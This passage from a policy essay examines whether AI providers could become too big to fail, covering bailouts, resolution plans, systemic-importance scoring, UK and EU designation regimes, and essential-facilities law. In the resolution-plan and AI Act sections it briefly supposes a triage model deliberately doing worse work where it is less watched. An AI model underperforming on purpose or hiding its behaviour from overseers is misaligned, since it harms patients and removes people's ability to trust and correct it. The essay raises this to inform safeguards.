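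Campaigners want politicians to rule one out now. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues that bailouts encourage reckless investment and damage trust in democracy. It also warns about covert bailouts, such as relief from taxes or legal duties, which attract less attention than buying shares or guaranteeing loans. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, make that accusation against a bill before Congress. (Matthew Scherer also wrote the institute's report.)

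The Pentagon's wartime dependence on Claude suggests that the institute goes too far in claiming that AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy. But the Pentagon then switched to other companies' models, which supports the narrower claim that the country can need AI without needing any particular provider.

The institute is more convincing when it says that technology companies are not like banks. A bank owes its depositors money on demand and can collapse in a weekend if they all ask for it. But AI companies borrow money, and the Open Markets Institute's *Brace for Impact*, written with Americans for Financial Reform, warns that weaknesses in the financial system could turn an AI crash into a financial crisis. If that is the main danger, regulators could require the lenders to hold more capital and let the AI company fail.

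Refusing a bailout also carries risks. Tom Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals, as happened after railway busts, unless regulators act first. The largest companies would be the buyers because, as AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* explains, they have enough money to survive years of losses and already own the cloud services that smaller developers need. Past busts left behind cheap infrastructure that benefited many people, but Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* gives reasons to doubt that an AI bust would do the same, except perhaps through open-weight models that remain available after their developers fail.

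Such a merger would force the hospitals to concede more at their next contract renewal. In the earlier example, an equal rival cut their concession from 35 to 4, and losing that rival would raise it back to 35. Switzerland accepted a similar loss of competition when it merged its two largest banks. A promise never to bail out an AI company therefore needs a plan for who gets its models, computers and customers.

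### A bankrupt provider and a missing system

The term "too big to fail" conflates two dangers that can occur separately. An AI provider's bankruptcy could hurt its investors and slow the economy, while losing its AI system could stop hospitals or banks from doing essential work.

The economist Dean Baker writes in *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (2026) that China's index of AI and technology shares fell by 40% in autumn 2026, even as more people used Chinese models and their share of the world market grew.

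A service can continue even when its provider goes bankrupt. Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* compares two companies that supplied computing infrastructure rather than AI models. Cyxtera, an American data-centre operator, entered court-supervised bankruptcy in June 2023. Its lenders committed up to $200 million to fund operations, and the company reported no interruption. UKCloud, which served British public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022. The government provided £20 million in working capital, and customers had moved to other providers by February 2023, reportedly without unexpected disruption.

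By contrast, Anthropic was solvent in June 2026 when export controls made it withdraw its two most advanced models.

| | Service continues | Service stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider solvent** | Claude at the Pentagon during the seven-month removal | Anthropic's two withdrawn models, June 2026 |
| **Provider insolvent** | Cyxtera, 2023 | UKCloud, after its customers had left |

Capital rules are meant to keep firms out of the bottom row. They do little about the top row, where a provider may be profitable and its system may work well, but customers want to leave and cannot. If the hospitals' provider triples its price, it has no losses for capital to absorb. Regulators cannot start a bank-style resolution either, because that power applies to firms that are no longer viable.

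More capital could even give the provider more leverage, because large reserves let it wait longer for its customers to give in. A surcharge might still help indirectly if it discouraged a provider from growing so large that no rival could replace it.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) propose applying the banking approach to AI. They define control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it without any AI system taking it. They worry that society has become less varied. By late 2025, three companies supplied about 88% of the AI models that businesses used through online interfaces. When many people make decisions, their varied mistakes partly cancel out, but a few similar models may all make the same mistake. Chin and colleagues suggest obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance, along with support for new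 competitors, to stop AI companies from becoming too big to fail and from gaining too much influence over important processes.

It makes sense to give more important companies heavier duties, but those duties would have to differ from a bank's, and Chin and colleagues do not specify them. Extra capital would not help patients if three models misread the same kind of X-ray, and it would not bring back a triage nurse. Requiring companies to prove every year that essential customers could move to another system within a set time would address Chin and colleagues' concern more directly. A regulator would still need a way to decide which companies owe such duties.

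### What a provider's resolution plan would contain

Even without capital rules, governments could require AI companies to have living wills, as banks do. When a bank fails on a Friday, regulators can use the weekend, while markets are closed, to prepare for Monday. Swiss officials cut the time they needed to carry out their plan for Credit Suisse from seven to ten days down to five. But emergency rooms stay open all weekend, so if the company behind the hospitals' triage model went bankrupt, its plan would have to keep the model running from the first minute.

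The plan should therefore specify who would take charge. A court-appointed administrator could run the model temporarily with the existing engineers, or a previously approved company could take over. The administrator could save money by not training new models, and could put customers who have no fallback ahead of those with less urgent uses. If the largest rival were the only company able to take over, the authorities would face the same problem the Swiss did, so the plan should name several candidates and test whether they could do the job.

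The new operator would need computers, which the failed provider may not own. Internet Policy Review describes data centres owned by separate companies with their own lenders. One such company borrowed $27.3 billion for a centre in Louisiana that Meta agreed to lease. The contracts set out how investors get their money back if the leases end, but not whether the services there would continue. The hospitals' contract would not bind those lenders. Regulators could require cloud hosts and data-centre owners to keep serving essential customers for a fixed period, at the usual price, while a provider is in resolution.

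The operator would also need the model's weights, stored with an independent custodian, and the right to use them. The plan should also cover the software that runs the model, its safety filters, customers' data and encryption keys, and the version each customer has tested. If the hospitals had approved the March version of the triage model, for example, the July version might give different answers from the one they tested. A second copy of the weights would give thieves another target, so the custodian would need security as strong as the provider's.

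The plan should also cover staffing. The Financial Stability Board found that American regulators needed workable plans for keeping key staff when the regional banks failed in 2023. AI engineers would quickly get offers from competitors and would be hard to keep by contract. The plan could set aside money for retention bonuses, and it should include written instructions that another team has followed in a drill.

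All this costs money when the provider has the least. An article in *Internet Policy Review* uses the term *continuity-funding gap* for the difference between what it costs to keep, move or safely close a service and the money that is legally available in time. Suppose that serving essential customers costs $10 million a day and moving them takes 90 days. That comes to $900 million, so a provider with $300 million reserved for the purpose has a gap of $600 million. It could close the gap with a larger protected reserve or with debt that turns into shares if the provider fails, so on this point the financial rules for banks do apply to AI providers.

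Governments would also have to agree on the plan across borders. Swiss regulators spent months working with American and British authorities, partly because some of Credit Suisse's bonds came under foreign law. An AI provider's weights might be in the United States, its data centres in Ireland and the hospitals it serves in Britain. If the US government blocked exports of the model, as it did in June 2026, a British court could not make the provider's American administrator supply it.

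These arrangements would keep the same model running under new management. That helps if the provider is bankrupt or making unreasonable demands, but not if the model itself is the problem. If engineers discovered that the triage model was deliberately doing worse work wherever it had less access, a new operator using the same weights would have the same problem. The plan would therefore also need a procedure for replacing the model with an older version, another company's model or people. The authorities would need to be able to start this procedure while the provider was still profitable.

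The older version might have the same fault, and other companies might lack spare computing capacity, especially if several were in financial trouble at once. The provider's plan cannot supply triage nurses, so the hospitals would have to keep some on staff.

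## How would a regulator decide that an AI provider is systemically important?

Governments need a way to identify the few AI providers that should have to write and test a resolution plan, because the work would be a waste of money for a company whose failure would do little harm. A firm has *systemic importance* if its failure or outage would damage a whole system and not only its own customers. *Designation* is the official decision to place a named firm under special rules for that reason.

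### How regulators score a bank

The best-known scoring method comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks*. The Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, agrees international standards for banks. It gives a weight of 20% to each of five categories:

- *Size*, meaning roughly everything the bank has lent, invested or promised.
- *Interconnectedness*, or how much the bank owes other financial firms and they owe it.
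- *Substitutability*, which the Committee judges by the bank's share of services such as payments and the safekeeping of other people's investments.
- *Complexity*, which includes complicated contracts and assets that are hard to value.
- *Cross-border activity*, since a bank with business in many countries is harder to wind up.

Regulators turn each measure into points by comparing the bank with a large sample of the world's biggest banks:

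Points = bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample × 10,000

A bank with 3% of the sample's payments gets 300 points for payments. Regulators average the measures within each category (with slightly unequal weights in substitutability), then average the five categories. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and a higher score brings a larger capital surcharge. The list published in November 2025 had 29 banks, according to Finadium's *Basel Committee details additional indicators in G-SIB assessment*.

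The 2019 edition of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks* calculates the score of a hypothetical bank. The bank scores 250 for size, 208 for interconnectedness, 392 for complexity and 63 for cross-border activity. It also has a fifth of all the investments that banks in the sample hold for safekeeping, which raises its substitutability score to 837. The Committee caps that category at 500, so the bank's final score, the average of the five, is 283. Without the cap it would be 350, enough to raise the bank's capital surcharge from 1.5% to 2%.

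The Committee capped the substitutability score because substitutability was affecting the overall scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting and safekeeping more than the Committee had intended. The cap may suit banks, whose losses can spread in several other ways. But a regulator who copied the method for AI would limit the influence of the category that most closely measures dependence on a provider.

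Another weakness of scores based on shares is that they can rank providers but cannot detect growing dependence on AI as a whole. The combined exposures of the sampled banks grew from about €66 trillion in 2013 to €112 trillion in 2024, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*. A bank that kept a 2% share throughout would have grown by 69% and still scored 200 for size. Likewise, if every hospital in a country dismissed its triage nurses and no AI provider gained or lost customers, no provider's score would change.

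### Scoring the hospitals' provider

Suppose a regulator adapts the Basel method for AI. The banking cut-off of 130 points would be too low, because AI has far fewer suppliers. The three companies that supplied 88% of business use in late 2025 averaged about 29%, or 2,900 points. So the regulator sets the cut-off at 1,000 points.

It then scores two invented companies. One is the ten hospitals' provider, a specialist whose triage model many other emergency rooms also use. The other is a much larger company that sells a general-purpose model that most of its customers could replace within a day.

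| Category | What the regulator measures | Hospitals' provider | General provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of spending on AI models | 400 | 3,000 |
| Interconnectedness | Share of other firms' software built on its models | 600 | 3,000 |
| Complexity | Share of custom connections that customers would have to rebuild | 500 | 2,500 |
| Cross-border activity | Share of AI services sold abroad | 200 | 3,500 |
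| Substitutability | Share of essential work that customers could not move elsewhere within a day | 3,500 | 200 |

The result depends on how much substitutability counts:

| Method | Hospitals' provider | General provider |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, substitutability capped at 500 | 440 | 2,440 |
| Equal weights, no cap | 1,040 | 2,440 |
| Substitutability 50%, other categories 12.5% each | 1,963 | 1,600 |

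Under the Basel rules, the hospitals' provider is not designated systemically important. With the same data on both companies, removing the cap puts it just over the threshold, and giving substitutability half of the total weight ranks it above the other company.

A weight of 50% is no more scientific than one of 20%, and both companies would have good reason to lobby over the choice. A regulator could avoid some of that argument by designating any provider whose loss would stop an essential function within a day, whatever its other scores. The Basel Committee uses market share as a proxy for substitutability, but a company can have a large share even if its customers could quickly switch to a competitor, so the regulator would also need a different measure of substitutability.

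### MetLife's victory in court

American regulators have tried to designate companies outside banking as systemically important, with little lasting success. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can put a non-bank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the secretary, decide that the company's distress or activities could threaten American financial stability.

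The Council designated four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, struck down its designation. The Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed distress and considered only the consequences, while denying that it had changed its approach. Collyer faulted the Council for this and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

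The government dropped its appeal in January 2018, and by that October none of the four companies was still designated. Regulators had released GE Capital because it sold most of its business, so designation did at least make one company smaller.

The Basel Committee also deliberately leaves out the likelihood of failure, because its method measures how much damage a failure would do. This is sensible, but MetLife's case suggests that an American regulator would have to announce the choice and apply it consistently. The likelihood of harm would be especially hard to estimate for an AI provider, because even a solvent company can exploit its customers' dependence, and a regulator could find little evidence of that intention before the company made a demand. A law for AI providers should therefore state that severe dependence is enough for designation, without any prediction of the company's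 conduct.

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council could not use its existing power to designate OpenAI or Anthropic as systemically important, because that power covers only companies with at least 85% of their revenue or assets tied to financial activities.

### Payment utilities are a closer match

Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the Council designate payment and clearing utilities, which move money between banks or stand between buyers and sellers of securities. In July 2012 it designated eight, including the operator of CHIPS, a network for large payments between banks. The Council considers how much money passes through a utility, which institutions depend on it and how its failure would affect them.

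This resembles the hospitals' problem more than MetLife's. An insurer may threaten the financial system because of its debts and investments, whereas people need a payment network for the service it provides every day. The rules for designated utilities put more emphasis on keeping that service running. Utilities that the Federal Reserve supervises must plan to restore critical systems within two hours of a disruption, and all designated utilities must give regulators 60 days' notice of changes that would materially affect their risks.

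Both rules would be useful for AI. Sixty days' notice might have been too long for GPT-4o, which people missed mainly for its warmth, but a hospital needs at least that long to test a new triage model. A two-hour recovery target would require a provider to show that its service could run somewhere else.

AI providers are only partly comparable to payment utilities, which do roughly the same thing for every customer. One AI model may draft emails for a bank and triage patients for a hospital, so the regulator would have to designate particular uses of a model. Otherwise, the provider would owe the same duties for drafting emails as for triage. Congress would also have to pass a new law, because an AI model is not a system for settling payments.

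### A council for technology

In *Systemically Important Technology*, David Zaring and Kevin Werbach (2023) argue that debates about speech, privacy and monopoly have distracted people from the damage a technology company could do by failing. They propose a law under which regulators would identify "systemically important network institutions" by criteria borrowed from finance, including size, interconnectedness and substitutability, and watch them more closely. Federal technology regulators would meet in a Technology Stability Oversight Council, modelled on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which designated MetLife as systemically important.

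Size alone would be a poor guide for such a council. At the start of 2021 the video-calling company Zoom had only about 4,400 employees, yet Zaring and Werbach find it hard to imagine how most large businesses, universities and schools could have worked through the pandemic without it. But they also mention several rivals, including Microsoft Teams and Google Meet, and say people needed Zoom "or something like it". This suggests that people depended on video calls in general more than on Zoom itself, so designating Zoom alone would have done little about that dependence.

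Their proposal also focuses more on failure than on leverage. They cite a journalist who spent six weeks in 2019 trying to avoid the big technology companies and went back because she felt she had no real choice. None of those companies had failed or was about to. A council that monitored only outages and bankruptcies would not flag a problem if the hospitals' provider kept its model running without interruption and tripled the price.

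The stronger argument for a council is that regulators need to share information. Banking, health and defence officials each know about part of a provider's business, and a council would let them combine what they know. The council would still need a legal test that could survive a lawsuit like MetLife's.

### Who is on the British and European lists

Britain has gone further than the United States in designating technology companies. Its regime for *critical third parties* covers suppliers whose disruption or failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to *Critical third parties* by the Financial Conduct Authority, one of three regulators that oversee these suppliers. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, usually on a regulator's recommendation, though it can act without one, as the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*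 explains. The process takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*.

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered British or European subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. According to *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four for their computing infrastructure. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). BlackRock supplies a platform for managing investments, and Form3 processes payments.

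The Treasury does not appear to have chosen any of the nine providers for their AI models. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* describes the first four as cloud services and technology providers and does not mention AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the nine.

In September 2025 the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies to ask how designation would affect them (Hillier, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*). In January 2026 the committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial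 services*). By early December it had acted on the recommendation for cloud providers but not for AI providers.

There is a reasonable case for having started with cloud providers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that the top three cloud providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that UK financial firms reported using for AI, while the top three model providers made up only 44% of the model providers reported. A bank may also depend more on a cloud provider that hosts its accounts than on an AI model that it uses only to summarise meetings.

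That case is getting weaker. Outside suppliers now provide 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rate as most important, up from 35% in 2024, according to a Bank of England and FCA survey described in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24% of respondents said they had deep knowledge of the outside systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house. The systems rated most important are only about 7% of all those reported, so the survey does not show that banks would stop working without them. But 40% of respondents consider critical dependence on third parties a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

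Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms in its international survey used OpenAI's models and 46% used Amazon's cloud. Firms could name several suppliers. The survey measured reliance, but firms might use OpenAI for work that they could move to another supplier in an afternoon.

Designating a cloud host protects its customers from only some ways of losing a model. Suppose a British bank uses an Anthropic model on Amazon's platform. Even if Amazon met every duty to keep its computers running, the bank could lose the model because Anthropic retired it or the US government ordered its withdrawal.

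The European Union has a longer list. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to finance since January 2025. In November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 technology suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). They include IBM and Tata Consultancy Services as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators began with the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

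DORA's criteria are the best existing model for a test of dependence. They require regulators to consider which financial firms use a supplier for critical work, whether real alternatives exist, and how hard it would be to move the firms' data and workloads. The hospitals' provider in the invented example would probably meet these criteria if it served banks.

Enforcement is harder. If a supplier ignores regulators' recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service. This threat works well when the firms could leave, but if they truly depend on the supplier, carrying it out would cause the disruption that regulators want to prevent, and the supplier knows it. Risk managers have also questioned how much control over American cloud companies regulators gain by listing some of those companies' European subsidiaries (Clancy and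 Pielichata, 2026, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*).

### Europe's test for AI models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the phrase "systemic risk" in a different sense, to describe AI models themselves. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

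Researchers often estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

Calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × units of training text

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion units of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Training one with 400 billion weights on the same text takes 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The presumption would therefore cover the larger model even if only a few researchers had ever used it, but not the smaller one, even if it were the hospitals' triage model and every emergency room in Europe needed it.

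The threshold can therefore fairly be criticised for measuring capability, and only roughly, when a regulator needs to measure dependence. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a count of registered users measures at most how many businesses rely on a model, and leaves out how hard it would be for them to replace it. For example, ten hospitals might be unable to switch quickly from a model that ten thousand firms could easily replace.

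The compute test still serves a purpose that lists of suppliers do not. DORA and the British regime apply to companies, which makes sense when the provider holds the leverage. If an AI system had its own aims, its capabilities would matter too, because a more capable model would be better at varying its work without anyone noticing. A regulator worried about both dangers would need to know what a model can do and who could manage without it. It should be most concerned about highly capable models that users could not manage without, such as one in an emergency room with no nurses.

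### Is AI critical infrastructure?

Officials and policy experts in the United States have discussed whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This is close to a definition of indispensability, but to the whole country rather than to a single customer.

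The government applies the definition through a list of sectors. In 2024 President Biden kept the list at 16, including finance, health care and information technology, and did not add AI. A separate sector would give AI companies a lead federal agency and a regular way to share warnings about attacks. But data centres and software companies already belong to the information technology sector, and a hospital's triage model arguably belongs to health care. Sector status alone would also impose few duties. By naming AI as a sector, the government would acknowledge that the country could not easily do without it, but would not identify which provider had to keep its service running.

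The US government has also used a narrower list of individual organisations. In 2013 President Obama ordered officials to identify infrastructure where a cyberattack could have catastrophic regional or national effects, and to notify its owners confidentially. The order excluded commercial information technology products, so it would be a poor fit for AI models sold to businesses.

A designation of systemic importance is meant to keep a provider's service running, but the government designated Anthropic in 2026 to remove it as a provider. An inventory of where the government and its contractors used Claude for essential work would have been more useful before the removal order than after it.

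### Would a place on the list give a provider more leverage?

Designation might strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. If the government declares that the country cannot do without a provider, investors may take that as an implicit guarantee of a rescue. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision acknowledges the cost of such guarantees for banks, which is partly why its list of systemically important banks comes with capital surcharges.

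The companies' behaviour suggests that the obligations of being listed often outweigh the value of any guarantee that comes with it. MetLife went to court to get off the American list, and GE Capital sold most of its business to leave it. Investors also knew which banks governments would protect long before anyone published a scored list. In 1984, they inferred it from a regulator's remarks about the 11 largest American banks.

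The consequences of designation matter more than the label. US law allows the Federal Reserve to lend to designated payment utilities in unusual or exigent circumstances, which gives them a prospect of public support. The British regime contains no such promise. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) stresses that oversight covers only the resilience of the services a supplier provides to financial firms, and that those firms must still manage their own suppliers. A regime for AI should copy this part of the British approach and reserve any emergency funding to keep customers operating, not to protect the provider's shareholders.

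Even if nobody expects a rescue, designation could give a provider leverage over its customers and regulators. The hospitals' provider could cite its designation in contract talks as official proof that they had no alternative. It could also resist a fine or a break-up by warning that either would endanger a service the regulator itself had called critical. Keeping designations confidential would make both tactics harder, but it would also hide the dependence from customers choosing a supplier. It is better to publish the list and require every company on it to help customers leave. A provider gains much less from being called critical if it has to prove each year that a hospital can move to a rival.

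### Dependence that no single sector can see

The British and European lists cover only finance, so a provider could be crucial to hospitals, tax offices and power companies without meeting their criteria. The UK government has drafted cyber security legislation that would let regulators designate critical suppliers to other essential services, with fines for breaking the rules and a right of appeal to a tribunal. However, this legislation deals with security, not with a supplier raising its price or retiring a model.

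Giving every sector its own list would still leave a gap, because the sectors' emergency plans may rely on the same spare capacity. Suppose one provider serves hospitals, banks, tax offices and power companies. If it failed, each sector would need 100 units of computing a day from other providers, which have 150 to spare. Each sector's regulator, checking only its own sector's plan, would conclude that there is enough spare capacity. But the four sectors together would need 400 units a day, 250 more than the other providers could supply.

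Each regulator did its job correctly, so stricter sector rules would not have found the problem. Someone has to examine the plans from all the sectors together. Zaring and Werbach's council could do this if it had the data, which could be collected in the way DORA's registers collect data on technology contracts. Hospitals, ministries and utilities could file similar records listing the AI model, the cloud host, the essential work the model does, and the provider they expect to use instead.

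The council could then decide in advance who would get the 150 units. Emergency rooms would presumably come before tax offices, which can collect money a week late. The council could also require providers to keep more capacity in reserve, or tell some organisations that their plan to switch to another model was unrealistic and they needed people who could do the work.

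## Could AI be an essential facility that must be opened to rivals?

An emergency plan can only share out other AI providers' spare capacity. To get more providers into the market, a government could require a leading company to let competitors use what it has built. Lawyers call an asset an *essential facility* if rivals need it to compete and cannot reasonably duplicate it. Judges developed the idea in cases about railways, power lines and telephones. They have applied it cautiously, because it forces a company to help its competitors.

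### Railways, power lines and telephones

In the early twentieth century, a group of railroads jointly controlled the terminals at St. Louis. Because of the city's geography, no other railroad could get in without using them. In 1912 the U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. St. Louis Terminal*, ordered the owners to let outside railroads use the terminals on equal terms, and threatened to break up the group if it did not comply.

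Otter Tail Power Company sold electricity to towns in the upper Midwest. Some of them wanted to run their own local systems with power from elsewhere, which had to come over Otter Tail's transmission lines. The company carried power for some other customers but refused to carry it for these towns, and in 1973 the Supreme Court ruled against it. The towns were in much the same position as a hospital that wants to leave its AI provider. The towns had a case under competition law because their new systems would compete with Otter Tail for local customers.

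A decade later the telephone company MCI won a similar argument. It sold long-distance calls in competition with AT&T, which also owned most of the country's local networks, and MCI's calls had to pass through those networks to reach people's homes. In the Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), AT&T appealed against a judgment of $1.8 billion. The appeals court ordered a new trial on the damages but agreed that AT&T had denied MCI an essential facility. Stanford's *The AT&T Breakup* lists what the court required a competitor to prove:

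- A monopolist controls the facility.
- The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
- The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
- It is feasible to provide access.

### The Supreme Court's doubts

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004) made such claims much harder to win. A 1996 law already required Verizon, the main local telephone company in New York, to share its network with competitors. In 1999 those competitors complained that many of their customers' orders were going unfilled, and regulators made Verizon pay $3 million to the Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A New York law firm that was a customer of AT&T, one of the competitors, sued on behalf of customers like itself, alleging that Verizon had neglected rivals' orders to discourage people from switching.

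Verizon won. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the court had never recognised an essential facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it now, because the 1996 law already gave Verizon's rivals access. He was also wary of forced sharing, because a company may invest less if it has to share the results, and its rivals may invest less if they can use its network. He added that judges would have to set prices and terms like central planners.

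Scalia left some room for claims. In an earlier case, a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski areas had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused even when the smaller company in effect offered to buy its tickets at full retail price. Turning down profitable sales suggested that the larger company wanted to harm a competitor. Scalia placed that case at or near the outer limit of what the law forbids.

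Scalia also wrote in the opinion that a company may lawfully have a monopoly, and charge monopoly prices, if it has not acted to exclude competitors. So if the ten hospitals' provider tripled its price and did nothing else, American competition law would probably give the hospitals no remedy.

### A newspaper in Austria and a charging app in Italy

European law has an explicit test of indispensability, which comes from a 1998 case about newspapers. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian daily. Mediaprint, a much larger group, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery service for newspapers, and Bronner wanted to pay to have his paper included. The EU's Court of Justice held that Mediaprint could refuse unless three things were true: the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner, Mediaprint had no objective justification, and the service was indispensable to his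 business, with no actual or potential substitute. Bronner had substitutes, because he could distribute his paper by post and through shops and kiosks. To show that a second home-delivery service was not a potential substitute, he would have had to prove that even a publisher with a circulation like Mediaprint's could not afford to set one up, not just that his own paper sold too few copies to support one.

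Under this test, a facility is essential only if a competitor cannot do business without it. A triage model could be indispensable to a hospital tonight and still fail the test, because another company could train a comparable model within two years.

In 2025 the Court of Justice relaxed the test for some digital platforms. The energy company Enel had launched JuicePass, an Italian app that helps drivers find and reserve charging points. Google would not make it work with Android Auto, its system for showing phone apps on a car's screen, and Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. JuicePass was succeeding without Android Auto, according to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025), so Enel could hardly have passed the Bronner test.

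A platform does not always have to be indispensable to rivals for a refusal to open it to be unlawful, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). Google had developed Android Auto for other companies to use and not only for its own business, so refusing access to an app could be unlawful if access would make the app more attractive and the refusal hindered competition. Google could still refuse if opening the platform would compromise its security or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to do the necessary work within a reasonable time, and it could charge an appropriate fee. Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM’s Decision* reports that Italy's highest administrative court then upheld the Italian competition authority's decision against Google.

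The scope of this exception is unclear. *Landmark Judgment in Refusal to Deal Doctrine*, a legal analysis of the ruling, argues that courts should not extend the exception beyond digital platforms. The paper also says it is uncertain how courts should decide whether a company developed a platform for others.

### Testing a leading AI model

Suppose a start-up sells triage software that runs on a leading provider's general-purpose model. The provider then launches its own triage product and cuts off the start-up's access to the model, and the start-up sues to restore it.

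Under the American test, the start-up would need to show that the provider has a monopoly. The three largest companies average only about 29% of business use each, and American judges rarely find that a company with less than half of a market has a monopoly. The start-up would have a stronger case if the court accepted a narrower market, such as models that a health regulator has approved for triage, where one company might have nearly all the sales.

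The start-up would also have to show that it could not reasonably duplicate the model. It cannot afford to train a frontier model, but several larger companies have trained comparable ones, and it could rent one of those or run an open-weight model on its own machines. New competitors have also appeared unexpectedly. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* reports that in early 2025 the small Chinese company DeepSeek met or exceeded the performance of the American giants with a fraction of their resources. A court would probably consider an alternative a reasonable substitute even if it were slightly worse at triage.

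The rest of the claim is easier to prove. The provider chose to do business with the start-up and then stopped, as the company in Aspen did, and it could restore the service quickly because its online interface already exists. In its defense, the provider might cite a shortage of computing capacity, or a fear that the start-up would use the model's answers to train a competitor. A demand for a copy of the weights would be much weaker than one for access through the interface. *Essential Facilities*, an academic article, argues that courts should not apply the doctrine to intellectual property at all.

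The start-up would probably lose in the United States because it has other models to choose from. It would lose more clearly under Bronner, because it would have to show that even a company as large as the provider could not train a comparable model, and several companies have trained one.

The Android Auto case gives the start-up a better argument. The provider sells its model through an interface meant for other companies' software, much as Google developed Android Auto for other companies' apps. If European judges accept the comparison, the start-up will not have to prove indispensability, but it will still have to prove that the provider is dominant. EU law presumes dominance at a lasting market share of 50%, though companies with lower shares are sometimes found dominant. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the competition economist Caffarra (2024) expected dominance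 to be hard to prove for a while, and it is still not much easier in a market with three large suppliers.

The answer would change if one provider moved years ahead of everyone else, developers stopped releasing competitive open-weight models, and the leader refused to sell to competitors. In a small market, one official decision might be enough. If a health regulator had approved only one triage model and a new approval took three years, a start-up that needed one could plausibly argue that it had no alternative.

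Both legal systems are harder on a company that withdraws access than on one that never gave any. A cautious provider might therefore keep its best model for its own products from the start, which would leave competitors worse off than under a more lenient law.

Even a strong claim would belong to the start-up, not the hospitals. In the Verizon case, three of the nine justices would have dismissed the suit without considering its merits, because the law firm was only a customer of the competitor that Verizon had allegedly harmed. The hospitals might get round this by setting up a joint triage service and selling it to other hospitals, which would make them competitors, as the towns were in the Otter Tail case. European law also forbids dominant companies from exploiting their customers directly, but Caffarra observes that authorities hardly ever use that rule because there is so little case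 law.

### Chips and cloud computing

An essential-facility claim may be stronger lower in the AI supply chain. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that people debating how to regulate AI have paid too little attention to who controls the layers of that chain, several of which are highly concentrated. In an earlier policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023), they warned that such concentration could discourage investment and innovation, harm users, and threaten national security and resilience. They want governments to set rules for these markets in advance, such as barring a company that controls one layer from competing with its customers in another. Such rules could apply before any company had been refused access, whereas the start-up can sue only after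 the provider has cut it off.

The American designer Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. Under the four-part test from the MCI case, a claim for access to either would face different obstacles:

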